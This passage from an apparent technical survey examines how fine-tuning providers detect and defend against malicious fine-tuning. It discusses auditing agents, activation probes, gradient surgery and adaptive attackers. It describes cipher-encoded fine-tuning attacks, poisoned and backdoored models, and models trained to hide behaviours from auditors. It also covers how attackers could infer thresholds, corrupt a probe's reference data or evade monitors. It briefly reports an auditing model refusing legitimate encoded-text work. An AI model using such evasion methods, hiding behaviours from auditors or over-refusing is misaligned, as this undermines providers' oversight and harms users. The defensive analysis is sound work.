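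The AI judge hardly helped, which fits the idea that records that look fine cause the damage. Influence scores helped all three models, and the models mostly kept their general abilities. But the attack still worked at least 30% of the time, so removing a fifth of the data solved only a small part of the problem. The scores came from a different model than the ones the team tuned, which suggests that a provider could score a file once and reuse the scores for several models.

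Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, found a similar gap between identifying risky records and making a file safe by removing them. They used the model's internal representations to pick the 1,000 riskiest records from Alpaca. After tuning on these, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of harmful requests on a standard test, compared with 18.5% after tuning on 1,000 random records and 3.5% before tuning. But when the team removed the riskiest records from three specialised datasets before tuning the same model, the benefit over random removal ranged from about four percentage points for code to none for mathematics. Probably either the remaining records do some of the same damage or specialised files contain fewer very risky records.

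Influence scores can also help explain a fault after training. Reddy and colleagues took models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and compared each training record with the models' bad answers. A random insecure record scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% for a Qwen model. The comparison needed examples of the bad behaviour, which a provider screening a new upload wouldn't have unless it had guessed what to look for.

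### What false alarms cost

Attackers are probably rare among customers, so most alarms will be false even at a low false positive rate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 jobs are attacks and the provider uses Egler and colleagues' auditor with access to the records alone. At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor catches about 23 attacks and flags 999 harmless jobs, so roughly one alarm in 44 is real. At a 5% rate, it catches 43 attacks and flags 4,995 harmless jobs, so one alarm in 117 is real. If 1,000 of the jobs were attacks instead, about one alarm in five would be real at the 1% rate.

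At the stricter setting, a person who reviewed 300 records from each flagged file would read about 300,000 records to confirm 23 attacks. The review might still miss them, because the records in these attacks mostly look harmless to a reader. It would take less work to use the data check to decide which tuned models get a more thorough test.

Deleting suspicious records instead of rejecting the whole job reduces the harm from each false alarm but affects more customers. Reddy and colleagues' method removes a fixed 20% of records, so the insurer would lose 200 of its 1,000 letters even if all of them were harmless. The losses can also be uneven. Among the mathematics records in Tulu 3, the method removed 7.9% of one collection and 19.4% of another, and it tended to discard simple arithmetic word problems. If it treated short, direct replies the same way, the insurer could lose most of its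 examples of the style it wanted the model to learn.

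## Checking the trained model and its use

After training, the provider can question the tuned model directly instead of predicting what a file will teach it. But the provider still has to choose the questions, and a model that answers all of them safely may be dangerous when used by the person who trained it.

### Why a standard safety test can miss the harm

Suppose all of the insurer's records open with the same instructions, telling the model it is a claims handler. The tuned model will write in the house style when it gets those instructions and may write much like the base model when it doesn't. A tester who left them out might conclude that the tuning had hardly worked.

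Harmful behaviour may likewise appear only in certain contexts, such as under a particular system prompt, after a specific phrase, or in answer to encoded requests. A tester who has only the model doesn't know what triggers the behaviour, unlike the customer who wrote the training data.

In audits by Egler and colleagues, one tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 84% of test requests under the standing instructions in its training file, and to 10% under ordinary instructions. For a tuned GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.3% and 0.7%. At 0.7%, a standard test would find about two harmful answers in 300, which gives a provider little reason to block the model.

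Let $H(M, c)$ be the share of harmful requests that model $M$ answers harmfully under condition $c$. A standard test measures $H(M_D, c_0)$, where $c_0$ is an ordinary conversation. The provider would rather know

$$\max_{c \in C(D)} \big[ H(M_D, c) - H(M, c) \big]$$

where $C(D)$ is the set of conditions that a tester can find in the dataset. The subtraction matters because some instructions make even an untuned model misbehave. For the GPT-3.5 Turbo model, the base model's rate under the same instructions was 0%, so tuning accounted for all 84 points. A tester therefore needs the dataset and both models. Searching for the worst condition also has a cost, since a tester who tries enough of them will find one that makes a harmless model look bad.

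### An auditor with the data and both models

The auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues has all three. It judges a job before the provider releases the tuned model, and it can use six tools, in any order and as often as it likes:

- open single records;
- get a summary of the whole file;
- send the same prompt to the base model and the tuned model;
- run a standard safety test, the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues collected;
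- run that test under a condition taken from the data;
- write and run short programs, for example to decode an answer.

The team fine-tuned eight harmful and five harmless models through OpenAI's service, whose own checks stopped none of the attacks. The harmful models differed in when the harm appeared, and the team confirmed that each attack worked before including it. The team trained the harmless models on the Kashmiri and protein files, two general instruction datasets, and insecure code presented as teaching material.

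With each set of tools, Claude Sonnet 4 audited eight harmful models and five harmless ones 20 times each, for 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The team didn't use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with encoded text and some weapons questions. A provider may therefore need to exempt its auditing model from the provider's own filters.

The table shows how often audits of harmful models raised an alarm at three false positive rates. The last column gives the AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

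| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test alone | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models alone | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Records alone | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Records and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Records, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Records, questions, adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
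| Records, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Records, questions, adapted test, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All six tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

An auditor that could only question the models did barely better than chance. Adding the standard test to the records and questions raised detection at the 1% rate from 20.3% to 35.6%, and letting the auditor adapt the test to the file raised it to 47.7%. With all six tools, the auditor caught every attack at least once. It did worst on the model trained on number sequences from a misaligned model, where the file contains almost no clue about what to test.

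### What the 1% false positive rate rests on

At a threshold of 9 out of 10, the all-tools auditor caught the harmful model in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%) and raised one false alarm, which accounts for its 1% false-alarm rate. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, it catches only 10 of the 160. The headline detection rate of 56.2% therefore depends on whether the provider accepts that one false alarm.

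One alarm in 100 independent trials is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%, at 95% confidence. That range is too narrow here, because the 100 audits cover only five models and repeated audits of one model aren't independent. Even if none of five harmless models had set off an alarm, the share of harmless models that do could be as high as 45%.

The 56.2% is also the best of nine results on the same 13 models, so it is probably partly luck. The auditor with the adapted test but no summaries caught 45.3% with no false alarms and had the highest AUROC of the nine, so a provider might do better with fewer tools.

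Some of the false alarms are arguably correct. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very usefully, and the auditor got the model trained on Alpaca to list ways of destroying property. The study counts both models as harmless because nobody meant any harm. That label suits a provider that wants to find attackers, but not one that wants to keep weakened models away from the public.

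Now suppose that 10 of 10,000 jobs are malicious. At the published rates, the auditor would catch about 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs. With $\pi$ for the share of malicious jobs, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.562}{0.001 \times 0.562 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.053$$

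or one alarm in 19. That is better than the one in 44 for an auditor with the records alone. But if the true false positive rate were 5.4%, the provider would flag about 540 harmless jobs, and one alarm in 97 would be real.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056% for half the alarms to be real. Showing that an auditor achieves this would require testing it on more than 5,000 harmless jobs without a false alarm. No published study uses close to that many, but a provider has that many in its own records.

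Combining audits catches more attacks. Egler and colleagues also gave ten finished audits of the same model to another auditor, which could investigate further before giving a final score. Using only the records and questions, this combined audit caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A single auditor tends to fixate on whatever it opens first, and ten are less likely to all fixate on the same thing.

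The auditor reads the training file, so an attacker could try to use the file to mislead the auditor. The team tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expected that a more skilled attacker might succeed.

### Auditing models in 2026

Later work shows how much harder auditing is without the dataset. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The best extra tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

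Those numbers look similar to the ones for fine-tuning audits, but they come from an easier task. The agent knew that every model had a behaviour to find, and it could make ten guesses. The benchmark has no harmless models, so it can't measure a false positive rate. The gains came mostly from models trained on documents that describe the behaviour. They were modest for models trained on example conversations, which customers of a fine-tuning service usually upload.

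Giving an auditor more tools or information can make it less effective. In *AuditBench*, a tool meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that auditors given an outside codebase sometimes drew out less bad behaviour, and that transcripts of the target's past behaviour did not convincingly help. A provider should therefore retest the whole auditor whenever it adds a tool.

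*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) covers a narrower case, in which poisoned data makes a model misbehave on one type of task, such as writing code. In one test, 16 of 72 poisoned Llama-3.1-8B models misbehaved on at least 60% of attempts. The method identified the right task for 15 of those 16 and raised no alarms on 18 clean models. The result is strong for attacks that work well, but with only 18 clean models tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as 15%.

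Other methods compare the base and tuned models directly. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next word. Small shifts in those probabilities can reveal what the tuning was for, even on unrelated text and when most of the training data looked normal. Comparing only the finished answers is less sensitive. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two methods compared a model's answers before and after tuning on 1,000 ordinary prompts. Tuning had taught the model to assume its user was a woman, but both methods missed this because the assumption rarely showed on those prompts.

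*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the two models' activations, which are their internal representations of the same prompts. The method needs only 10 to 30 prompts and no examples of harm. In tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter model tuned on medical data, it separated contaminated from clean models almost perfectly when 1% of the data was harmful. Harmful answers appeared only when that share reached 7.5%, even with a technique that exaggerates the effects of tuning.

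This result comes from only four models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters, and one of the four gave clearly weaker results. The gap between clean and contaminated models grew only from 3.28 standard deviations at a harmful share of 1% to 3.67 at 20%. A score that measures contamination should rise far more than that, so this one may partly reflect some other difference between the training runs. The alarm threshold also comes from clean models tuned on data from the same field, and a provider has no matching clean dataset to compare with a customer's.

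### Three ways to monitor conversations

Traffic monitoring has one advantage over any test before release: the provider doesn't have to guess the condition that makes the model give forbidden help. To get that help, the attacker has to supply the condition in a prompt, which passes through the provider's servers. The monitor still has to recognise the condition when it appears.

The provider can use a separate model to check each prompt and answer. The customer has had no influence on this model, so the provider can trust it, but it may be unable to decode messages in an encoding that only the tuned model has learned. The provider could also have the tuned model check its own conversations. The tuned model can decode them, but the customer's data may have trained it to label everything safe.

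A probe combines some of the strengths of both. It is a small classifier that reads the tuned model's activations $h(x)$ for a prompt $x$ and computes a score

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}$$

with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that the provider has learned from labelled examples. The provider flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. A model that can answer an encoded request has to work out what it means, so the meaning should be present in the activations even if nobody at the provider can read the text.

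### The CIFR benchmark

In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark called CIFR to compare these monitors. The provider sees every prompt and the tuned model's activations. The team tuned Llama-3.1-70B on several harmless datasets, covering general chat, protein research and imitation of a stronger model. They also produced seven harmful models, each answering harmful requests in a different encoding. They trained the probe on four of the encodings and kept the other three for testing.

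The table compares the probe with a Claude Sonnet model from 2024, the tuned model itself and OpenAI's public moderation tool. The last column gives the lowest accuracy on any harmlessly tuned model. The test for these models mixed ordinary prompts with openly harmful ones.

| Monitor | Encoded harmful requests caught, average | Worst encoding | Lowest accuracy, harmlessly tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
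| Moderation tool | 0.03% | 0% | 65.9% |
| Separate model | 89.5% | 45.8% | 83.0% |
| Tuned model itself | 96.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| Probe | 99.4% | 96.8% | 99.6% |

The advertised detection rate of over 99% is true on average, but on one unseen encoding the probe caught 96.8%. The paper calls its false positive rates low to moderate, and its accuracy figures count false alarms and missed harm together. If half the prompts in the last column were harmless, an accuracy of 99.6% would allow a false positive rate of up to 0.8%.

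The high detection rate is harder to interpret because the team sent the seven harmful models only harmful encoded requests, in both training and testing. A probe that flagged all encoded text, whatever it meant, would have scored just as well on them. The team also found about 100 independent directions in the activations that each separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. They took this as evidence that the model represents harm in many ways, but the obvious difference between encoded and plain text could produce the same pattern. Testing the same models on harmless encoded requests would show whether harm or encoding explains these results, and whether the probe would flag an honest customer, such as the insurer with its internal claim codes.

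CIFR covers one kind of attack. It has no uploads with a few harmful records among many, no planted triggers and no harmless records chosen for their effect on refusals. The team also did not test the probe against the method Davies and colleagues used to show the limits of per-record checks, or against an attacker who knew about the probe. The probe did poorly on encodings when trained only on plain text, but adding one family of encodings to its training data improved it greatly. A provider would therefore need to know roughly what kind of attack to expect.

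### How tuning disturbs a probe

Every training job changes the activations that a probe takes as input. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small base models and applied them unchanged to updated versions. Compressing the models did little damage to the probes' performance, but after fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC, and about 14% became unusable. CIFR's probe held up better, probably because it was trained on several tuned models instead of the base model alone.

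Duan repaired the damage without new labels by running the same prompts through both models, learning how the activations had moved, and correcting for the shift. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

After a model update, a probe can still rank prompts correctly but flag far too many harmless ones. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in newer versions of the models. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in their main tests.

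AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when an update changes how many prompts a fixed threshold flags. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, and the threshold is set to flag 1% of them, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the order stays the same, but the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the average and flags about 15% of harmless prompts. An update can also lower the scores. After one update, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

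The remedy is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold again. A fine-tuning provider would do this after every job, with its own prompts. Shire and Kim found that if an attacker could plant well-chosen harmful prompts in 1% of that set, the new threshold would catch at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A misuse attacker could plant such prompts if the provider used the customer's traffic as the reference set.

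They also tested an attacker who controls the update itself. In three of five attempts, this attacker weakened detection for one category of harm without triggering either of the checks that use no new labels. Testing on labelled harmful prompts that the provider had held back did reveal the loss. The attacker could train the weights towards a chosen effect on the probe. A customer who only uploads records can't do this directly, so the result is closer to an upper limit for most hosted services.

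Probes also flag harmless requests that sound harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts in an independent test. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of an insurer's 200 conversations and catches half of an attacker's 200, the insurer would get about two flags and the attacker about 100, so counting flags by account easily separates them. But a security company with 200 conversations, whose ordinary questions all sound harmful, would get 58 to 84 flags. The provider therefore has to know what a customer does before it can interpret the count.

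A probe for one type of harm doesn't cover others. The one in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies a fixed policy on hacking to one model. Extending it to biological weapons would take new training data, a new policy and new tests. It is not yet known whether the probe works on other deployed systems.

### What each check costs

A probe takes almost no extra compute to run, because it uses activations the model already computes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their probes for detecting hacking requests performed about as well as a separate Gemini model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using that model for everything, at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Their findings informed the probes Google now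 uses in Gemini. Attackers who adapted to the monitor remained a problem. The study also covered only prompts, so harm that appears only in the answer could go undetected.

The table applies these ratios to 1,000 conversations of 1,200 tokens each. The monitor returns a one-word verdict and costs $1.50 per million tokens, the price of untuned Gemini 3.5 Flash implied by Google's price list. The estimate for the standard test uses the price of a tuned version and 1,000-token answers, and excludes the cost of judging them.

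| Check | Cost |
|---|---|
| Standard test, 330 requests | About $4.60 per job |
| One audit with records and questions | About $1 per job |
| Ten combined audits | At least $10 per job |
| Separate model reads everything | About $1.80 per 1,000 conversations |
| Probe, with a separate model for uncertain cases | About 4 cents per 1,000 conversations |
| Probe alone | Well under a cent per 1,000 conversations |

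The audit figures come from Egler and colleagues, whose average training job cost $120. One audit took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of that price. It would add about 3% to the insurer's $30 job on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and ten audits would add a third. The $1 excludes the safety tests and summaries, so the all-tools auditor costs more. Having a separate model read everything would add about 13% to the $14 the customer pays for 1,000 conversations, and more if that model writes out its reasoning first.

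Combining checks at different stages can help only if they miss different attacks. In tests by Li and colleagues, defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another. An auditor and a separate traffic monitor may share a weakness, since an encoding that one language model can't decode may also get past the other.

A provider could release the models that an audit flags, roughly 106 out of 10,000, instead of blocking them. A separate model would read all of their conversations, while a probe would monitor the other models. If each flagged customer had 50,000 conversations a month, the extra reading would cost about $9,500 a month in total. The 100 honest customers would keep their models, and the 6 attackers would have to get each request past a second check.

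## Stating what each side knows

A provider can check a job far better if it knows what kind of attack to expect, and an attacker who knows how a check works is more likely to get past it, so the knowledge entry of a threat model should cover both sides. For the 2023 test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was enough to write that the customer knew OpenAI screened uploads but did not know how strictly. A current service needs a longer entry, because providers now run more checks and attackers have had years to read about them.

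Li and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into three parts: the task and its data, the tuning settings, and the defences. A misuse attacker wrote the data and can look up most of the settings, so the only uncertainty is how much they know about the defences. Someone who poisons another company's data may know none of the three. The table lists questions to ask about a misuse attacker and the provider.

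| Side | Does it know or have this? | Usual answer for a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Harmful requests paired with refusals | Yes, if it trained the base model. A cloud company that resells the model may have to collect its own |
| Provider | Harmful requests paired with harmful answers | Some, but perhaps none on the attacker's subject |
| Provider | The kind of attack | Not for a new job |
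| Provider | The customer's real purpose | Only what the customer has told it |
| Attacker | The base model | Its name and behaviour, but the weights only if it is open-weight |
| Attacker | Which checks the provider runs | Partly, from its documentation |
| Attacker | The thresholds | No, but rejections give clues |
| Attacker | A similar model to practise on | Yes, since anyone can download an open-weight model |

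"The provider has harmful examples" is too vague. Li and colleagues warn that a defence may fail or even backfire if the harmful behaviour in those examples differs from what the attacker is after. The entry should give the number of examples, their subjects and their language:

> The provider has 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, all in English and none about insurance fraud. It has only the customer's statement of what the job is for. The attacker knows the base model's name and the published test categories but not the thresholds. They have practised on an open-weight model and may submit three jobs.

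*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) is a good example. Its defender has the original model and the tampered one but not the attack data, except in one experiment, where the defender is a provider that controls the training. The paper also limits its results on mixed data to accidental contamination and excludes attackers who choose the harmful share, so those results don't apply to a misuse attacker.

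### Keeping the examples apart

Researchers use harmful examples to simulate the attack, build the defence and test the tuned model. Huang and colleagues say that each purpose needs different examples. If the provider already had the attacker's examples, it could find them by matching the text and delete them, and it would need no other defence. If the defence and the test share examples, the defence can also pass by memorising them. A model trained to refuse 500 particular requests may refuse all of them but still answer other harmful requests.

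Using different records is only a minimum, because two records from the same collection often share a subject and style. Li and colleagues report that even a small difference between the defender's data and the attacker's can make RepNoise, a well-known defence, nearly useless. A stricter test takes the attack from another collection or uses a type of attack the defender has never seen. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* does the latter by reserving some families of encodings for testing.

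### Resistance and stability

Huang and colleagues set two conditions for a defence. Resistance means that harmfulness is low after enough training steps on the customer's data, and stability means that the model loses little or no performance on the customer's task.

Each goal has its own measure. The harmful score $H$ is the share of harmful test requests that the tuned model answers harmfully. Task accuracy $A$ is the share of the customer's task that it gets right, on examples kept out of training. With $M_D$ for the model tuned without the defence and $M_D^{*}$ for the one tuned with it, the goals are

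$$H(M_D^{*}) \le h \qquad \text{and} \qquad A(M_D) - A(M_D^{*}) \le \delta$$

The threat model has to specify the limits $h$ and $\delta$, for example 5% and one percentage point. Neither measure shows whether the model has started refusing harmless requests outside the task, so a model that refused everything except claims letters could meet both goals.

Harmful scores from different papers are hard to compare because some papers count the answers that a moderation model flags, while others have GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The models that judge the answers also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested one moderation model and found that it wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless records and missed 7.71% of harmful ones. At that error rate, a perfectly safe model would have a harmful score of nearly 4%.

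"Enough training steps" is the vaguest part of the definition. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers on defences often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, but that the best defences have withstood only several hundred in tests by outsiders. Five passes over 5,000 records in batches of ten take 2,500 steps, so one ordinary job could exceed what the best defences withstood in those tests. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences built into a model before tuning get weaker the longer an attacker trains, and tests this on six such defences with 9,000 harmful records.

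### Defences before, during and after tuning

Most published defences change the training instead of inspecting the data or the finished model. The table lists examples, mostly from Huang and colleagues' survey, and what each one requires.

| When | Defence | How it works | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Vaccine | Trains the model to keep refusing while its internal representations are disturbed | Example refusals |
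| Before | Booster | Simulates a step of harmful training and teaches the model to learn little from it | Harmful answers similar to the attacker's |
| Before | CTRAP | Sets a trap, so that harmful training ruins the model's general ability | The same |
| During | SafeInstr | Mixes refusals into the customer's records | More refusals for larger files |
| During | BackdoorAlign | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests after a secret prefix, then adds the prefix to every prompt | Control of all prompts, and a prefix that stays secret |
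| During | Seal | Drops the records that do most to weaken refusals | Harm concentrated in records it can remove |
| After | Safe LoRA | Projects the weight change onto directions linked to safety | The model's weights with and without safety training |
| After | Antidote | Sets the weights it identifies as harmful to zero | Harmful examples to find them with |

A defence applied before tuning adds no work to each job, but the provider has to build it without knowing anything about the customer. Booster and CTRAP therefore depend on a good guess about what attackers will upload. CTRAP could also ruin the model of an honest customer who forgot to clean the data.

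Defences that act later can use the customer's data or the tuned model, but this doesn't guarantee they work. Hu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA alongside GradShield on openly harmful records. With Safe LoRA, the model complied with 99% of harmful requests, compared with 98% without any defence.

Huang and colleagues decline to say which type of defence works best against which attack, because the tests differ too much. Of the 31 defences they compare, ten had been tested only on openly harmful data, ten only on benign data, eight on both, and just three on anything more sophisticated.

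### Gradient surgery

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that acts during tuning. The provider needs a small trusted dataset of harmful requests to which it knows the model should respond safely. At every training step, it computes a gradient $g_u$ from the customer's records and a gradient $g_s$ from the trusted dataset. If $g_u \cdot g_s$ is negative, the gradients conflict, and a step that improves the model's performance on the customer's task makes the model less safe.

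In that case, the method removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes safety:

$$g_u' = g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s$$

If there is no conflict, $g_u'$ equals $g_u$. The weights then move against $g_u' + \rho\, g_s$, where $\rho$ sets how much the safety data count.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_u = (3, -1)$ and $g_s = (0, 2)$. Their dot product is $-2$, so they conflict. The formula gives $g_u' = (3, 0)$, which keeps the customer's change to the first weight and removes the change to the second. With $\rho = 1$, the total is $(3, 2)$.

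The safety gradient comes from comparing the model in training, with weights $\theta$, to a frozen copy of the base model, with weights $\theta_0$. The loss measures how far their probabilities for the next token have drifted apart on the trusted requests $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

This teaches the model more per example than a single correct refusal would, because it covers every possible next token. With only ten trusted examples, the harmful score was 4.6%, compared with 31.5% for the usual training on refusals.

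In the main test, the team tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 records that mixed a sentiment task with openly harmful answers. The defence had 100 trusted examples, though 20 worked about as well. The table shows the harmful score at three values of the harmful share $p$, followed by averages over five values from 5% to 25%. PTST, one of the comparison methods, leaves out the model's safety instructions during tuning and restores them afterwards.

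| Method | $p$ = 5% | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 25% | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.8% | 49.4% | 94.3% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 16.7% | 37.5% | 22.8% | 94.2% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 7.3% | 19.7% | 11.7% | 93.4% |
| Gradient surgery | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 93.7% |

At $p$ = 5%, all three defences do about equally well, and gradient surgery outperforms the others only as the harmful share rises. It meets both goals here, though it lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. The average harmful score was also low for Llama-3-8B (2.9%) and Qwen2.5-7B (5.8%). But the method used 3.8 times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary tuning. If the price rose in proportion, the insurer's $30 job would cost about $114. A version without the frozen copy used only about twice as much memory and time as ordinary tuning, but had a harmful score of 11.7%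 at $p$ = 20%, compared with 4.4% for the full method.

The surgery removes little of the customer's gradient. Even when every record was harmful, the cosine similarity between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient was only −0.16, so the projection would leave about 99% of the customer gradient's length. Much of the protection may come from the safety gradient that the method adds at every step.

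Conflict between gradients also doesn't explain all the damage that tuning does. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tuned models, without this defence, on the 100 innocent records that conflicted least with safety. These records did less damage than random ones, but attacks on the tuned models still succeeded more than 52% of the time. For such data, the provider would have to rely on the added safety gradient. That gradient is an average, so it can hide a large loss on a few trusted examples. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which compares its method with SafeGrad, instead limits the share of examples on which safety gets much worse.

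Yi and colleagues' assumptions about what each side knows favour the defender. They took the harmful records and the trusted examples from the same collection, and the test requests from the collection that one was based on. A provider whose trusted examples were all about violence might detect no conflict in records about fraud. The main experiments also didn't include an attacker who knew about the defence.

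### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows or learns the defence and adjusts to it. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of AI systems that look up documents, testing a defence only against attacks that predate it establishes nothing. The paper's own attacker made the defence perform considerably worse by knowing a single fact about one filter.

How well a defence works can depend heavily on whether the attacker knows about it. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studied attacks that infer whether particular data was used in training. One defence reduced the attack's AUROC to 0.548, barely better than guessing, but an attacker who knew about the defence raised it to 0.694.

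A threat model should specify what the attacker knows and can do, because "adaptive" can mean anything from having read a help page to having a copy of the filter. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attacker the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and allows up to ten rounds of queries. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests attackers who change the training settings, the loss or the order of the data. Customers can change the loss on Tinker but not on an ordinary supervised fine-tuning service.

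Security engineers generally assume that attackers will find out how a defence works, so they try to rely only on secrets they can easily replace, such as passwords. BackdoorAlign follows this principle with a prefix of 150 random tokens, which a customer is unlikely to guess even after reading the paper and the provider can replace for the next job. A secret threshold is much weaker protection. If a provider rejects files when its filter flags more than a certain share of the records, a customer who is allowed to retry can use each verdict to halve the range of possible thresholds, narrowing it to one percentage point in about seven attempts.

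### When an attacker can try again

Repeated attempts help even an attacker who learns nothing from them. If the provider catches each malicious job with probability $d$, and the attempts are independent, then for $n$ attempts

$$P(\text{at least one passes}) = 1 - d^{\,n} \qquad P(\text{none is caught}) = (1-d)^{n}$$

With $d = 0.56$, roughly the best detection rate that Egler and colleagues report at a 1% false positive rate, an attacker who makes three attempts has an 82% chance of getting at least one model through. But the chance that none of the three jobs is caught is only about 8.5%.

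If the provider closes the account the first time it catches a malicious job, the attacker succeeds only if the first job passes, a 44% chance. To hold an attacker with three attempts to 44% by detection alone, the provider would have to catch 82% of malicious jobs, and for ten attempts, 94%. Closing accounts therefore matters as much as detection. The benefit disappears if the attacker can easily open new accounts, since three accounts with one attempt each bring the attacker's chance of success back to 82%.

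Honest customers also submit more than one job. At a 1% false positive rate, a customer with 20 jobs has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, again assuming independence. Closing accounts only after a second alarm would reduce this to 1.7%, but would raise the attacker's chance from 44% to 69%. Having a person review the first alarm would be better, particularly because false alarms tend to recur. A customer who tunes on Kashmiri text, for example, will probably set off the same alarm every time.

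The independence assumption affects the estimate for attackers too, because 0.56 is an average over eight attacks, some much easier to catch than others. Suppose the provider catches half of all attackers on 90% of their attempts and the other half on 22%. The average is still 56%, but the chance that at least one of three attempts passes falls from 82% to 63%, while the chance that none is caught rises from about 8% to 24%. Closing accounts is then less effective, because the attackers who are hardest to catch set off few alarms. The threat model should give detection rates for each type of attack where available.

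### How TamperBench varies the attacker

TamperBench gives its attacker nearly complete knowledge and full access to the weights. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of attack and model and keeping the most harmful result. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied with harmful requests. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search produced models that complied readily but had lost much of their ability, such as Qwen3-8B, whose test score fell from 59% to 18%.

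Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74, including five with added defences. The team then tested seven pre-tuning defences on three models. On two of these models, four of the defences changed the average score under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. An earlier re-test of two pre-tuning defences also found them much less effective than first reported, though Huang and colleagues describe the re-test's claims as controversial.

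Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the team also tried an attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They adjusted the settings of two defences to resist it, then let the attacker search for new settings in response. Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.

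In the insurer's file, 2% would be 20 harmful letters, so the weaker attack looks more like a customer's uncleaned data than a determined attempt at misuse. Similarly, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another defence, CRL, reduced the average harmfulness score after innocent tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but left the average under malicious attacks at 0.85. A provider could reasonably use CRL to protect careful customers but shouldn't expect it to stop anyone else.

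A hosted service would treat each of the 40 combinations as a separate job. If each job independently had a 56% chance of being caught, the attacker would have practically no chance of finishing the search undetected. An attacker who practises on an open-weight model avoids this problem, but the best settings for that model may not work as well on the hosted one. TamperBench also provides little evidence about gradient surgery, because it concentrates on defences that act before tuning.

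## Judging whether an assumed attack is realistic

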